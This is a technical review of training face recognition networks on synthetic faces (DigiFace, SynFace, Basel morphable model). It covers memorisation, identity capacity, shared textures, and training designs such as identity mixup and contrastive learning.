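In *SynFace*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 10,000 synthetic people with 50 generated pictures each. They also made a synthetic copy of LFW, giving the poses, expressions and lighting of the original photographs to synthetic people who were not in the training set. The network reached 99.98% on this copy, or about one mistake in 6,000 pairs, but only 88.98% on the real LFW. Accuracy can therefore drop by at most 0.02 points between the training people and new synthetic people, while it drops by 11 points between synthetic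 and real faces.

The network could compare synthetic people it had not seen in training almost perfectly, which is good evidence that it had not simply memorised its training people. It may still have relied on cues that are reliable only in synthetic faces. A network trained on photographs scored 98.85% on the synthetic copy of LFW and 99.18% on the real LFW, so the synthetic pairs were not unusually easy for every network.

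The result has limits even for generated faces. Qiu and colleagues found that images of the same synthetic person varied too little, and they suspected that different people also looked too alike. Some held-out people may therefore have closely resembled people in the training set. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare lookalikes.

Direct evidence is missing for rendered faces. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the people a network was trained on with held-out people from the same morphable model. Borsukiewicz and colleagues came close in their 2026 benchmark study, since seven of the networks they tested on synthetic datasets had also been trained on synthetic faces. But they drew pairs at random from each dataset and did not separate people who were in a network's training data from people who were not.

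Researchers could use DigiFace to test what a network has memorised. They could leave some of its 208 skin textures out of training, then create two groups of people the network has not seen, one with textures from training and one with the omitted textures. If accuracy fell only for the second group, the network would depend on particular textures rather than particular people.

Swapping textures between people would test the balance between shape and skin. Let $f(s_a,t_b)$ be the embedding of a picture with person $a$'s head shape and person $b$'s texture. The quantity

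$$D=\cos\big(f(s_a,t_b),f(s_b,t_b)\big)-\cos\big(f(s_a,t_b),f(s_a,t_a)\big)$$

is positive if the network finds the mixed face more similar to the person who supplied the skin, and negative if it finds it more similar to the person who supplied the head. Each picture should have a different pose and light, so that the network cannot simply match pixels. If $D$ were high for training people and much lower for held-out people, the network would have memorised individual textures. If it were high for both, the network would have learned to compare skin in general.

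*3DB* (2021) ran a similar test on object recognition, rendering eight 3D objects with seven animal-skin textures. On pictures that the networks had classified correctly with the original texture, the change lowered accuracy by 90 to 95%. Such a test shows which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, but not how much it needs each one when they agree, a distinction drawn in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026). A network that follows the skin in a mixed face might still recognise an ordinary face quite well by its shape. To find out, researchers would also have to remove one cue at a time, for example by giving everyone the same texture.

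Researchers have swapped parts of faces between photographs to see what drives recognition, as in *What makes you, you?* (2022). A mixed face has no correct identity, so the results would need human judgments for comparison. Hair is simpler to test, because a haircut doesn't change who someone is. With DigiFace, researchers could render one head with two hair styles and measure how much lower the similarity is than between two pictures that share a style. A large drop would mean that the network ties identity partly to hair style.

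## How many different people a morphable model can supply

Öztürk and Marcel found that signs of memorisation weakened as the number of people in the training set grew, which suggests training on as many people as possible. A morphable model seems ideal for this, because a program can keep drawing new sets of coefficients from a continuous distribution without ever repeating one. Bae and colleagues write that their 511 scans can yield an infinite number of identities, limited in practice only by the computing and storage the pictures require.

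The number of people a viewer or a network could tell apart is smaller than the number of codes, and it depends on who is comparing the faces and how many mistakes are acceptable.

### Counting people who can be told apart

The number of lookalikes rises quickly as a dataset grows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the population. DigiFace's 110,000 people form about six billion pairs. If a network confused one random pair in a thousand, each person would have about 110 lookalikes. If it confused one in a million, most people would have none, but the dataset would still contain about 6,000 confusable pairs.

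Kim and colleagues use the term identity capacity for the number of well-separated people a generator can produce. Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023), in *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, estimated an upper bound on it from the embeddings of generated faces. They assume that the embeddings of the whole population fill a round cap on the sphere, with angle $\theta$ from its centre to its edge, and that one person's pictures fill a smaller cap with angle $\phi$. Both caps grow by an angle $\delta$ that depends on the permitted false accept rate. The capacity is then the ratio of their areas,

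$$C=\frac{A(\theta+\delta)}{A(\phi+\delta)},$$

where $A$ is the area of a cap with the given angle. For StyleGAN3, a generative network trained on photographs, the bound was 1.43 million people at a false accept rate of 0.1%, about 18,000 at 1% and only 562 at 10%. For the generator introduced in *DCFace* (2023), whose pictures of each person vary more, it was 11,900 at 0.1%.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors. In 512 dimensions, the area of a cap grows roughly with the 511th power of the sine of its angle, so raising the sine by 1% multiplies the area by about 160. StyleGAN3 also has no setting that produces several pictures of one person, so Boddeti and colleagues had to use real faces in LFW to estimate how much pictures of one person vary.

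*DCFace* reports a direct count of about 60,000 distinct people among 200,000 samples, five times the supposed upper bound. The likely reason is that the count used one picture of each person, while the bound allows for how much a person's pictures vary. The chance that the next sample would show someone new fell from 24% after 100,000 samples to 15% after 200,000.

Boddeti and colleagues tested no rendered faces. *HoneyFaces* (2016) gives an idea of how many different faces a statistical face model can produce. It built its face space from 500 training faces and discarded any synthetic face too close to an earlier one, yet it still produced about $2^{36.5}$ faces, or 97 billion. However, it measured closeness within the face space, so we can't tell from this result how many of those faces a recognition network could distinguish.

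*On the Capacity of Distinguishable Synthetic Identity Generation under Face Verification* (2026) applies recognition networks to DigiFace, using 24 pictures of each of 250 people. It uses 50 people to set the threshold, at a false match rate of one in a thousand, and the other 200 to count distinguishable identities. This test can reveal lookalikes among the 200, but it cannot determine the maximum number of distinguishable identities, which may be in the thousands or millions.

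### What the scans leave out

Sampling more faces from a morphable model fills the same range more densely but hardly widens it. Among 10,000 faces sampled from the Basel Face Model, the most extreme value of any one coefficient is typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the average, and among 100,000 it is about 4.4. Every face is the average plus a mixture of the differences between 200 scanned heads, so the model cannot produce a nose outside those mixtures.

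The Basel scans are skewed towards young white people, which narrows the range further. Kortylewski and colleagues think this is probably one reason their networks did worse on photographs. Suppose ten of the 200 scans came from one under-represented group. Ten heads can differ in at most nine independent directions. A designer could increase the group's share of the dataset by drawing extra codes near those ten heads, but most of the variety among the new people would have to come from differences measured in other groups.

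DigiFace has more scans, and its designers can use the skin textures in any proportion. Bae and colleagues describe the texture library as diverse in skin colour and age and show 40 examples, but they give no breakdown by group.

Measurements of demographic spread come mainly from generated faces. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024) used automatic classifiers to compare three generated datasets with the photographs used to train their generators. The generators largely reproduced the demographic make-up of their sources, though some small groups shrank. The classifiers labelled 80.5% of CASIA-WebFace as white, and 80.2% of SFace, the dataset generated from it. In FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from Flickr, they labelled 4.0% of the faces as 60 or older, compared with 0.6% and 0.2% in the two datasets whose generators were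 trained on it.

SFace also had a larger majority of men than CASIA-WebFace. The size of the increase is unclear because the published shares of men and women in SFace add up to 106%. The age figures are rough, since the age classifier was right only about 60% of the time on its own test data. A morphable model should behave similarly if the program draws codes at random, because those codes follow the distribution of the people who were scanned.

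A designer can also balance a dataset across demographic groups. Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, asked text-to-image generators for 200 people in each of 56 combinations of age group, gender and race. They trained networks on these people and tested them on four groups of real faces, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The standard deviation of accuracy across the groups was 1.24 points with one balanced dataset and 3.03 with photographs of about as many people. But the photographs gave higher accuracy for every group, and their lowest result, 81.8% for African faces, was above the balanced dataset's highest, 79.4% for Caucasian faces.

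Korshunov and colleagues also measured how far each synthetic person was from the most similar other person in the same dataset. These distances tended to be smaller than among real people in all the synthetic datasets they examined. One of them, Digi2Real, consists of DigiFace renders that a generative network has made more realistic, so its lookalikes could come from the original heads or from the network's changes.

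### When two codes look like one person

Different codes can produce lookalikes because many coefficients have effects too small to notice in a small face crop. The codes themselves are rarely close. Among 110,000 random Basel codes, even the closest pair would be about 22 apart, compared with a typical distance of 28. In DigiFace, about 29 million pairs of people also share a skin texture, so some of them may differ only in subtle details of head shape and hair.

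Two codes that produce indistinguishable pictures act like a label error, because the same face has two names. The ArcFace loss shows what this does to training. Leaving everyone else aside, the network can do no better than to place both people's pictures and both of their weight vectors at the same point. With the usual scale of 64 and margin of 0.5 radians, each picture then costs

$$\log\Big(1+e^{64(\cos 0-\cos 0.5)}\Big)\approx 7.8 ,$$

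while a picture of a well-separated person costs almost nothing. Further training cannot lower this cost unless the network finds some difference between the two people. If the only difference is a small mole that stays in place in every render, the loss rewards the network for learning that mole. Near-duplicates can therefore encourage memorisation even though they add people to the dataset.

*Vec2Face* (Wu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used generated faces to measure how similarity between identities affects recognition accuracy. Each training set had 10,000 people and 500,000 pictures. Average accuracy on the five usual benchmarks was 64.62% when the average cosine similarity between people was 0.88, 77.65% at 0.70, 78.67% at 0.56 and 88.04% at 0.01. The first three datasets are extreme, because nearly everyone in them looks alike. They confirm that lookalikes reduce accuracy, but the reduction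 would be far smaller in a dataset with a few thousand confusable pairs among billions.

Some resemblance is useful, since a network must learn to separate similar people. Reducing the average similarity between people from 0.01 to 0.003 lowered accuracy to 86.60%. On DoppelVer, a benchmark of real lookalikes that Wu and colleagues also used, training on 10,000 well-separated generated people gave 86.91%. Training on 300,000 raised this to 90.49%, still below the 95.11% from training on CASIA-WebFace. Two similar synthetic people are a good training example if they differ in ways that also distinguish real people, but closer to a label error if they differ only in a detail that would not persist on real skin or hair.

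To avoid near-duplicates, designers can reject a new code that lies too close to an earlier one. *On the use of automatically generated synthetic image datasets* (2021) describes using this method for 11,000 people generated with StyleGAN2. These synthetic people still varied less than real ones, because a minimum distance removes duplicates but doesn't add new kinds of face.

### More people or more pictures of each

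Every picture takes about the same amount of computing to render, so a designer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between more people and more pictures per person. Bae and colleagues tested this choice with 500,000 DigiFace pictures, combining people who had 50 pictures each with people who had five each.

| People with 50 pictures | People with 5 pictures | LFW | CFP-FP | CALFW | Average of five benchmarks |
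|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 94.38 | 84.07 | 76.72 | 81.53 |
| 8,000 | 20,000 | 94.80 | 84.79 | 77.65 | 82.24 |
| 6,000 | 40,000 | 95.22 | 85.24 | 78.32 | 82.69 |
| 4,000 | 60,000 | 95.45 | 84.83 | 79.10 | 82.95 |
| 2,000 | 80,000 | 94.82 | 84.09 | 78.37 | 82.51 |
| 0 | 100,000 | 94.45 | 83.34 | 77.28 | 81.64 |

Using ten times as many people with a tenth as many pictures of each barely changed the average accuracy, from 81.53% to 81.64%. The best mixture reached 82.95%. Each figure appears to come from a single training run, but the average rises and then falls steadily across six datasets, which makes the pattern more convincing than a single comparison would. Bae and colleagues' explanation is that having many people teaches the network to separate faces, while having many pictures of each person teaches it to ignore pose, light and accessories. Accuracy on CFP-FP dropped when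 each person had only five pictures, which fits this explanation.

The comparison probably understates the value of more people. The people with five pictures each had only one outfit, a restriction that lowered scores by 1.4 points on average in the accessory experiment, so the largest population had a disadvantage unrelated to its size. The comparison also lacked a dataset with a uniform, intermediate number of pictures per person, such as 25,000 people with 20 pictures each. The mixture may have done best only because it avoided both extremes.

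With a fixed number of DigiFace people, extra pictures of each person soon seem to stop helping. In the pose experiment, 18 random pictures of each of 10,000 people gave an average of 81.02%, half a point less than with 50 pictures each.

With generated datasets, the number of pictures per person at which accuracy levels off varies. *Identity-driven Three-Player Generative Adversarial Network for Synthetic-based Face Recognition* (Kolf, Rieber and colleagues, 2023) introduced IDnet, a generator trained to keep its people distinct. With about 10,600 people, average accuracy was 79.61% for ten pictures each, 80.04% for 20 and 79.13% for 60. With the older SFace generator, it rose from 71.91% for ten pictures to 77.71% for 60. Kolf and colleagues suggest that IDnet's pictures show each person more consistently, so the network needs fewer of them to learn where to place that person relative to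 others. With the generator of Wu and colleagues, accuracy rose from 75.02% for five pictures to 89.45% for 20 and 92.00% for 50, but was only 92.03% for 80. The right number evidently depends on how much each new picture adds and how reliably it shows the same person.

More pictures per person may do harm that doesn't show up in average accuracy. When Korshunov and colleagues went from 16 to 32 pictures per person with one of their generators, average accuracy on the five benchmarks rose from 85.0% to 86.2%, but the true accept rate on IJB-C at a false accept rate of 0.01% fell from 68.9% to 9.0%. Something in their training or testing procedure may have caused the drop, because their network trained on CASIA-WebFace reached only 15.9% on the same measure, while Wu and colleagues obtained 83.44% with the same photographs.

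### Doubling the Basel population

A designer who can produce more pictures can add people without giving up existing pictures. When Bae and colleagues went from 500,000 pictures of 10,000 people to the full DigiFace dataset of 1.22 million pictures and 110,000 people, average accuracy rose from 83.45% to 85.32%. The result was less encouraging in 2018, when Kortylewski and colleagues used the Basel generator to increase the number of synthetic people from 10,000 to 20,000. They kept 100 pictures of each person, so the total number of pictures also doubled, to two million.

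| Training data | Multi-PIE | LFW | IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 synthetic people | 0.893 | 0.801 | 0.625 |
| 20,000 synthetic people | 0.899 | 0.771 | 0.546 |
| 10,000 synthetic people, then photographs | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.906 |
| 20,000 synthetic people, then photographs | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.924 |

Of the networks trained only on renders, the one trained on twice as many people did worse on both collections of web photographs. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest this "might be due to some overfitting to the synthetic domain", meaning the network had adapted too closely to the look of the renders, which is different from memorising individuals.

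The results fit their guess fairly well. Accuracy rose slightly on Multi-PIE, whose controlled laboratory pictures resemble the renders more than web photographs do. After further training on photographs, the network trained on the larger population was more accurate on all three benchmarks, so it had learned something useful from the extra people. The training also used no augmentation, while the DigiFace training, in which more people and pictures together raised accuracy, did.

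The experiment still cannot confirm the explanation. If training used the same number of passes through the data, doubling the number of pictures also doubled the number of updates to the network. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers report only one result for each dataset. A test on held-out synthetic people would have shown whether accuracy rose on renders while it fell on photographs.

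In a second paper from the same group, Kortylewski and colleagues report that halving the number of people from 20,000 to 10,000 lowers accuracy after training on photographs, from 96.0% to 95.6% on LFW and from 92.4% to 90.2% on IJB-A. This is hardly an independent replication. The figures for 20,000 people match those in the first paper exactly, while those for 10,000 differ slightly from the earlier 95.8% and 90.6%. The second paper is inconsistent about whether the number of pictures stayed the same. The first paper's gain of 0.2 points on LFW is no larger than the difference between the two papers' results for 10,000 people, but the gain of about two points on IJB-A looks more solid. Neither paper separates the effect of more people from that of more pictures.

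Generated faces show no such fall. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of people from 10,000 to 20,000, with 50 pictures each, average accuracy rose from 92.00% to 92.47%. It reached 93.52% with 300,000 people and slipped to 93.24% with 400,000. CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photographs of fewer than 11,000 people, gave 94.79%. Thirty times as many synthetic people added about 1.5 points and still gave lower accuracy than the real photographs, so a shortage of people cannot be the main weakness of that synthetic data.

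### Sharing skin textures

DigiFace gets its 110,000 people from only 208 skin textures, which looks like a serious limit on variety. Bae and colleagues tested whether the number of textures matters by creating 1,200 people and dividing them equally among 50, 100, 150 or 200 textures.

| Textures | People per texture | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 75.04 | 69.47 | 74.79 |
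| 100 | 12 | 74.84 | 70.62 | 75.43 |
| 150 | 8 | 73.01 | 71.48 | 74.89 |
| 200 | 6 | 73.37 | 71.45 | 74.90 |

Quadrupling the number of textures made almost no difference to the average. Bae and colleagues conclude that texture variety probably matters less than variety in head shape and surroundings. The same texture can look very different on another head or with other hair.

The shortcut argument could also explain why the average stayed flat as textures were added. Identifying one of 1,200 people takes 10.2 bits of information. A network that recognised the texture perfectly would still need 4.6 bits from shape, hair or other features with 24 people per texture, but only 2.6 bits with six. Adding textures could therefore help by showing the network more kinds of skin and hurt by making skin a better shortcut. The average would stay flat if these effects were about equally strong.

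As the number of textures rose from 50 to 200, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on the pose benchmark CFP-FP and rose by 2.0 on AgeDB-30. CPLFW, the other pose benchmark, barely changed. These results seem to come from single runs, so any explanation is speculative. Sharing textures may have taught the network more about shape, which helps it match frontal and profile views, while more textures may have prepared it better for changes in ageing skin.

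The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because it changed the variety of skin and the amount of sharing at the same time and measured only accuracy on photographs. It also omitted the most revealing case, in which each of the 1,200 people has their own texture.

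## Dataset and training designs meant to prevent memorisation

Designers can build a dataset so that no easy cue identifies a person, or change the training task so that learning such cues helps less. Most of the evidence for these measures is improved accuracy on photographs. This evidence is indirect because accuracy can also rise for other reasons. No published study appears to have tested directly whether these measures reduce memorisation.

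| Measure | Effect on accuracy with photographs | Evidence on memorisation itself |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing skin textures between people | Almost none (rendered faces) | None |
| Sharing hair styles between people | Unknown | None |
| Drawing nuisance values independently of identity | Gain from several outfits per person (rendered faces) | None |
| Minimum distance between people | Gain up to a point (generated faces) | None |
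| Adding new people during training | Unknown | Indirect: larger sets of photographs show weaker signs of it |
| Identity mixup | Gain (generated faces) | None |
| Contrastive training without identity labels | About the same as with labels (generated faces) | None |
| Predicting the identity code | Unknown | None |

### Sharing skin textures and hair styles

When synthetic people share skin textures, a texture alone cannot identify any one of them. Sharing also does little harm, since Bae and colleagues found that the number of textures hardly affected average accuracy. However, a combination of shared assets can still be unique to one person, so it matters how the designer assigns them.

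Suppose a dataset has 1,000 people, 50 textures and 20 hair styles. If the designer uses each texture and hair style equally often, 20 people share each texture and 50 share each hair style. A network that identifies people by texture alone would be right 5% of the time, and one that uses hair alone would be right 2% of the time. But there are $50\times20=1{,}000$ texture-hair pairs, so if the designer uses each pair once, every person has a unique pair. The network can then identify everyone from skin and hair without learning head shape.

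Assigning textures and hair styles to people at random helps only a little. Some pairs go to several people and others to nobody, but about 368 of the 1,000 people still have a pair that nobody else has. A better plan is to combine each texture with only four of the hair styles, and each hair style with only ten of the textures. This leaves 200 pairs, each shared by five people.

| Assignment | Pairs in use | People per pair | Best accuracy from texture and hair alone |
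|---|---|---|---|
| Every texture with every hair style | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Random | About 632 | 1.6 on average | About 63% |
| Each texture with four hair styles | 200 | 5 | 20% |

With five people sharing each pair of texture and hair, the network has to distinguish them by head shape and anything else in the identity code, such as eye colour. Eye colour could partly defeat this design, because if there were four equally common eye colours, drawn at random, about a third of the people would again have a unique combination of texture, hair and eye colour.

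This plan has two drawbacks. Hairstyle now depends on skin texture, because each texture appears with only four styles, so the network sees fewer combinations. There are also 2,000 pairs of people who share both texture and hairstyle, and if two of them have very similar heads, the dataset gives one face two labels. The designer can avoid the first drawback by creating 5,000 people and using all 1,000 combinations of texture and hairstyle, still with five people in each. The extra head shapes take no effort to generate, but the designer must then render five times as many pictures or a fifth as many of each person.

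### Drawing nuisance values independently of identity

If a designer resamples pose, lighting, background and accessories for each image, these factors can't reveal who the person is. The renderer records their values, so the designer can easily check this by training a simple classifier to identify people from those values alone and testing it on other images of the same people. The classifier should do no better than chance. It would do better on the part of DigiFace with one outfit per person, because each person's glasses and hats stay the same across images.

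Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of varying pose, expression and lighting by training networks on 5,000 generated people with 50 pictures each. Accuracy on LFW was 74.55% when all three were fixed and 88.75% when all three varied. Varying expression alone gave 73.72%, but their generator produced mostly smiles, so this is weak evidence about expression in general.

For generated faces, more variation can also change who the picture shows. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe balancing varied pictures of each person against clear separation between people as the central difficulty in building synthetic datasets. In *Synthetic Face Datasets Generation via Latent Space Exploration from Brownian Identity Diffusion* (2024), Geissbühler, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel pushed the pictures of each person further and further apart. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 67.55% to 80.69%, then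 fell to 52.19%, barely better than guessing. A renderer avoids this problem because the identity code stays fixed.

Drawing features such as glasses independently for each image removes a little useful information, because someone who wears glasses in one photograph is more likely than a stranger to wear them in the next. But glasses are easy to take off, so a recognition system probably loses little by ignoring them.

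### Setting a minimum distance between people

Requiring a minimum distance between synthetic people keeps near-duplicates out of the dataset. The simplest method is to reject any candidate too close to an earlier person, but this becomes slow as the dataset grows because more candidates are rejected.

Geissbühler and colleagues instead start with a random population and push people apart. They treat each person as a soft ball in the embedding space of an existing face recognition network. Balls that overlap repel each other according to the loss

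$$L=\frac{k}{2}\sum_{a<b}\max(0,\;d_0-d_{ab})^2 ,$$

where $d_{ab}$ is the angle between the embeddings of people $a$ and $b$, $d_0$ is the desired minimum and $k$ sets the strength of the force. A second, weaker force pulls everyone towards the centre of the generator's range, where its pictures look most realistic. The minimum is a soft one. With $d_0$ at 1.4 radians and 10,000 people, each person still had about 300 others closer than that.

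They tested the method with StyleGAN2, a generative network, and trained a recognition network on each population. Random sampling gave an average accuracy of 73.38%.

| Desired minimum angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.2 radians (69°) | 72.97% |
| 1.3 radians (74°) | 75.46% |
| 1.4 radians (80°) | 77.44% |
| 1.5 radians (86°) | 77.85% |
| 1.6 radians (92°) | 76.10% |

The difference between 1.4 and 1.5 radians is too small to matter, since another run with apparently the same settings as the 1.4 run gave 77.95%. The clearer pattern is that spacing helps, but only up to about the distances found between real people. *HoneyFaces* had already chosen its minimum distance so that the distances between synthetic faces matched those between real ones. *HyperFace* (2024) also spreads people across the embedding space, but keeps them within the part that real faces occupy.

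Synthetic people can be as well separated as real ones and still be less useful for training. Wu and colleagues call a person well separated if their average embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.4 with that of everyone else in the dataset. One of their generated datasets had about the same share of well-separated people as CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, but training on it gave an average accuracy 2.79 points lower.

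The rule is hard to apply directly to Basel codes. The distance between two random codes is about 28 and hardly varies, so a minimum distance of 22 would reject almost nobody in a population of 110,000. With a minimum of 26, a new random code would be too close to roughly 1,500 existing people, so the program would almost never find an acceptable one. Neither minimum would single out faces that look alike, because code distance gives visible and invisible differences the same weight.

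A designer could give more weight to the coefficients that observers notice most, using thresholds like those that Walter and Bex measured. Comparing rendered pictures by their embeddings from a recognition network would be more direct, but such networks are usually trained on web photographs. Geissbühler and colleagues used one trained on MS-Celeb-1M, one of the retracted datasets, so copying their method would lose part of the advantage of working from consented scans.

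### Adding new people during training

A network usually trains on the same dataset many times, 40 times in the case of DigiFace. Learning that a certain mole belongs to person 417 helps the network because person 417 reappears in every pass. If new people replaced the old ones after each pass, such knowledge would soon be useless, while the ability to compare faces would remain useful.

Nobody seems to have tested this with rendered faces. The nearest evidence is Öztürk and Marcel's finding on larger sets of photographs. Their networks saw a fixed set of people, so the finding supports using large populations more directly than it supports replacing people during training.

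DigiFace took ten days to render, so rendering a completely new dataset for each of the 40 passes would take 400 days on the same machines. Replacing a tenth of the people after each pass would take about 49 days. A simpler renderer could make replacing people during training practical, but the pictures would be less realistic.

Adding new people during training is harder with classification, because the softmax head needs a new weight vector for each person. The program could initialise each vector to the average embedding of that person's pictures. Triplet loss doesn't use these vectors, so the program can add new people at any time.

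Adding synthetic people introduces new cues only if their assets, such as textures, are also new. Each person added to DigiFace would have one of the same 208 textures, so the network could still memorise the textures and use them throughout training.

### Keeping people, textures and hair out of training

Validation lets a designer notice memorisation and stop training or change the data, though it does not prevent memorisation. The designer needs to exclude every image of some synthetic people from training and use them for validation, including some people whose textures and hair styles never appear in training.

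Extra people are easy to generate, but reserving textures and hair styles for validation leaves fewer for training. In the example with 50 textures and 20 hair styles, the designer might reserve ten textures and four hair styles. The 1,000 training people would then share 40 textures and 16 hair styles, with 25 people per texture instead of 20. Only 640 pairs of texture and hair style would be possible, so the designer would have to plan the assignment again. The validation result would also depend on just ten textures, so it would be safer to repeat the test with a different ten.

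Head shapes are harder to separate into training and test sets because they all come from the same components. A new random code is unlikely to be close to any training code, but the head it produces is still a mixture of the same scans. A stricter test would use people from a second morphable model, built from scans of other volunteers.

Qiu and colleagues' near-perfect result on held-out synthetic people shows why held-out people must differ from those in the training set. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) cites a finding that datasets made with DiscoFaceGAN, the generator they used, cannot contain more than 500 unique people. If so, almost every held-out person had a near-copy among the 10,000 training people. The same review found that the people in DigiFace seem to be properly separated, contrary to an earlier report.

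Held-out synthetic people also cannot replace real ones in the final test. That network's synthetic score alone would not have revealed its much lower accuracy on photographs. Synthetic validation may be least reliable at strict error rates, which depend on rare lookalikes. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) states that it is still unclear whether synthetic faces are realistic enough to set the match threshold for uses such as border control.

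### Mixing two identities

Qiu and colleagues' training method, SynFace, blurs the boundaries between people. Its identity mixup combines the codes of two random people and mixes their labels in the same proportion:

$$\alpha=\varphi\,\alpha_1+(1-\varphi)\,\alpha_2,\qquad \eta=\varphi\,\eta_1+(1-\varphi)\,\eta_2 .$$

Here $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the two identity codes, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are their labels, and $\varphi$ is a random multiple of 0.05 between 0 and 1. If $\varphi$ is 0.7, the image shows a face that is 70% person 1 and 30% person 2, and the network should split its prediction between them in the same proportions. DiscoFaceGAN can generate such a face because it takes morphable-model coefficients as input.

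Mixup could plausibly discourage memorisation because the correct label changes gradually as one face is blended into another. A network that relies on a single feature to assign an identity with full confidence will do badly on these blends. Qiu and colleagues, however, introduced mixup to add variety to the images of each person.

| People | Pictures of each | LFW without mixup | LFW with mixup |
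|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 83.85% | 87.53% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 88.75% | 90.95% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 88.22% | 88.32% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 89.90% | 90.87% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 88.98% | 91.97% |

The last three rows fit the memorisation account well. Without mixup, going from 20 to 50 pictures per person lowered accuracy by almost a point, as if the extra pictures had mainly helped the network memorise the people in the training set. With mixup, the same increase raised accuracy by 1.1 points. But these look like single runs. Mixup also creates faces that the generator would rarely produce, and because the generator yields so few distinct people, these new faces might account for the whole gain.

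Qiu and colleagues also tested the networks on faces that were 60% one person and 40% a random stranger, while keeping the first person's label. The network trained with mixup scored 97.30%, and a network trained on photographs scored 87.83%. They interpret the lower score as a weakness in handling mixed identities. It could equally be reasonable, because a face that is 40% someone else does not clearly show the labelled person.

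Using mixup with rendered people would raise some practical problems. The halfway point between two random Basel codes lies about 14 from the average face, compared with about 20 for a random face, so mixed faces look more average unless the program scales the mixed code back up. The program can blend skin textures point by point, although a mole on either original face becomes a faint mark. Hairstyles are harder to blend, so the program would probably have to take the hair from one of the original faces.

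### Contrastive training without identity labels

The softmax head stores a vector for each training person, so it is an obvious place for identity-specific knowledge to accumulate. Boutros, Klemt and colleagues (2022) removed the head in *Unsupervised Face Recognition using Unlabeled Synthetic Data*. Their method, USynthFace, uses contrastive learning, which only requires the network to recognise that two pictures belong together.

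For each synthetic person, DiscoFaceGAN generates two pictures with different pose, expression and lighting. The program then applies four random changes to each, such as rotation or altered contrast. One picture, the query $q$, goes through the network. The other, the positive key $k^+$, goes through a second copy of the network that changes more slowly. A queue holds the embeddings of $K=32{,}768$ earlier pictures of other people, the negative keys $k^-_i$. The loss is

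$$L=-\log\frac{\exp\big((f_q\cdot f_{k^+}-m)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big((f_q\cdot f_{k^+}-m)/\tau\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp\big(f_q\cdot f_{k^-_i}/\tau\big)} .$$

Each $f$ is an embedding, the margin $m$ makes the task harder, and $\tau$, set to 0.07, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls when the query is more similar to its partner than to anything in the queue.

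| Training data | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP | CALFW | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USynthFace, 100,000 people | 91.52 | 69.30 | 78.46 | 75.35 | 71.93 |
| USynthFace, 200,000 people | 91.93 | 71.23 | 78.03 | 76.73 | 72.27 |
| USynthFace, 400,000 people | 92.23 | 71.62 | 78.56 | 77.05 | 72.03 |

SynFace, which does use identity labels, reached 91.97% on LFW, so dropping the labels did not reduce accuracy on that benchmark. The benefit of more people is smaller than it appears in the table. The table's first row matches a run without a margin, and training on the same 100,000 people with a margin of 0.1 gave 92.12% on LFW. If the larger runs used that margin, as Boutros and colleagues seem to have intended, quadrupling the population added only about 0.1 points.

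The small number of unique people may be part of the reason. If DiscoFaceGAN can produce only 500 unique people, the queue contains about 66 near-copies of each query, and the loss trains the network to push them all away from the query. This would encourage the network to find trivial differences, much as duplicate labels do in classification.

USynthFace removes the stored vectors, but its training still rewards constant cues. It pairs two pictures as one person, so any feature that they share and the queue lacks will lower the loss. With rendered people, skin texture would be such a feature. Training would do less to encourage memorising each person's texture, but the network could still learn to compare textures instead of faces.

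### Hiding cues in the finished picture

The random changes that USynthFace applies add variety, and some also remove a cue altogether. Boutros and colleagues tested 15 of them one at a time. Turning some pictures grey raised accuracy on AgeDB-30 from 53.65% to 63.87%, the largest gain of the 15 on that benchmark, and on LFW from 81.53% to 83.05%. A network cannot rely on skin colour if the colour is sometimes missing. But AgeDB-30 contains photographs taken decades apart, so it probably includes black-and-white pictures, which may explain much of the gain there.

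Random erasing covers part of the face with a blank patch, so the network cannot rely on any one mark. Chung, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *SASMU* that applying it to every picture in SynFace's training raised accuracy on LFW by more than one point. When they trained on real photographs, turning 5% of them grey helped, but accuracy dropped quickly at higher rates, evidently because real skin colour carries useful information.

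### Predicting the code instead of the person

A renderer knows the full identity code of every face, so a network can learn to estimate the code instead of choosing a person from a list. The training loss is then the squared error

$$L=\|\hat c(x)-c\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat c(x)$ is the network's estimate from picture $x$ and $c$ is the true code. To compare two people, the system can use the estimates or the features in an earlier layer.

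This objective treats similar people more sensibly than classification does. Classification trains the network to separate two near-twins as much as any other pair, whereas with this objective a small difference in the code changes the loss only slightly. The final layer also stays the same size however many people are in the dataset.

The plain squared error gives a coefficient with no visible effect as much weight as one that changes the width of the jaw. It also does not rule out memorisation. Each Basel person has unique colouring, so the network could recognise a training person by their skin and output the matching shape coefficients without measuring the head. Sharing textures between people or adding new people during training would make that strategy less useful.

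Jozwik and colleagues trained two 16-layer VGG networks on pictures from the Basel model, one to name synthetic people and the other to estimate their codes. They then compared distances between faces in each network's best layer with human judgments of how different the faces looked. They did the same for a third VGG network, trained on photographs of real people.

With the first set of faces, neither Basel network did better than the one trained on photographs, and neither explained anything about the judgments that the other models did not account for. With the second set, the photograph-trained network again scored highest but was not significantly better than the Basel network trained on names. The comparison does not clearly favour either codes or labels.

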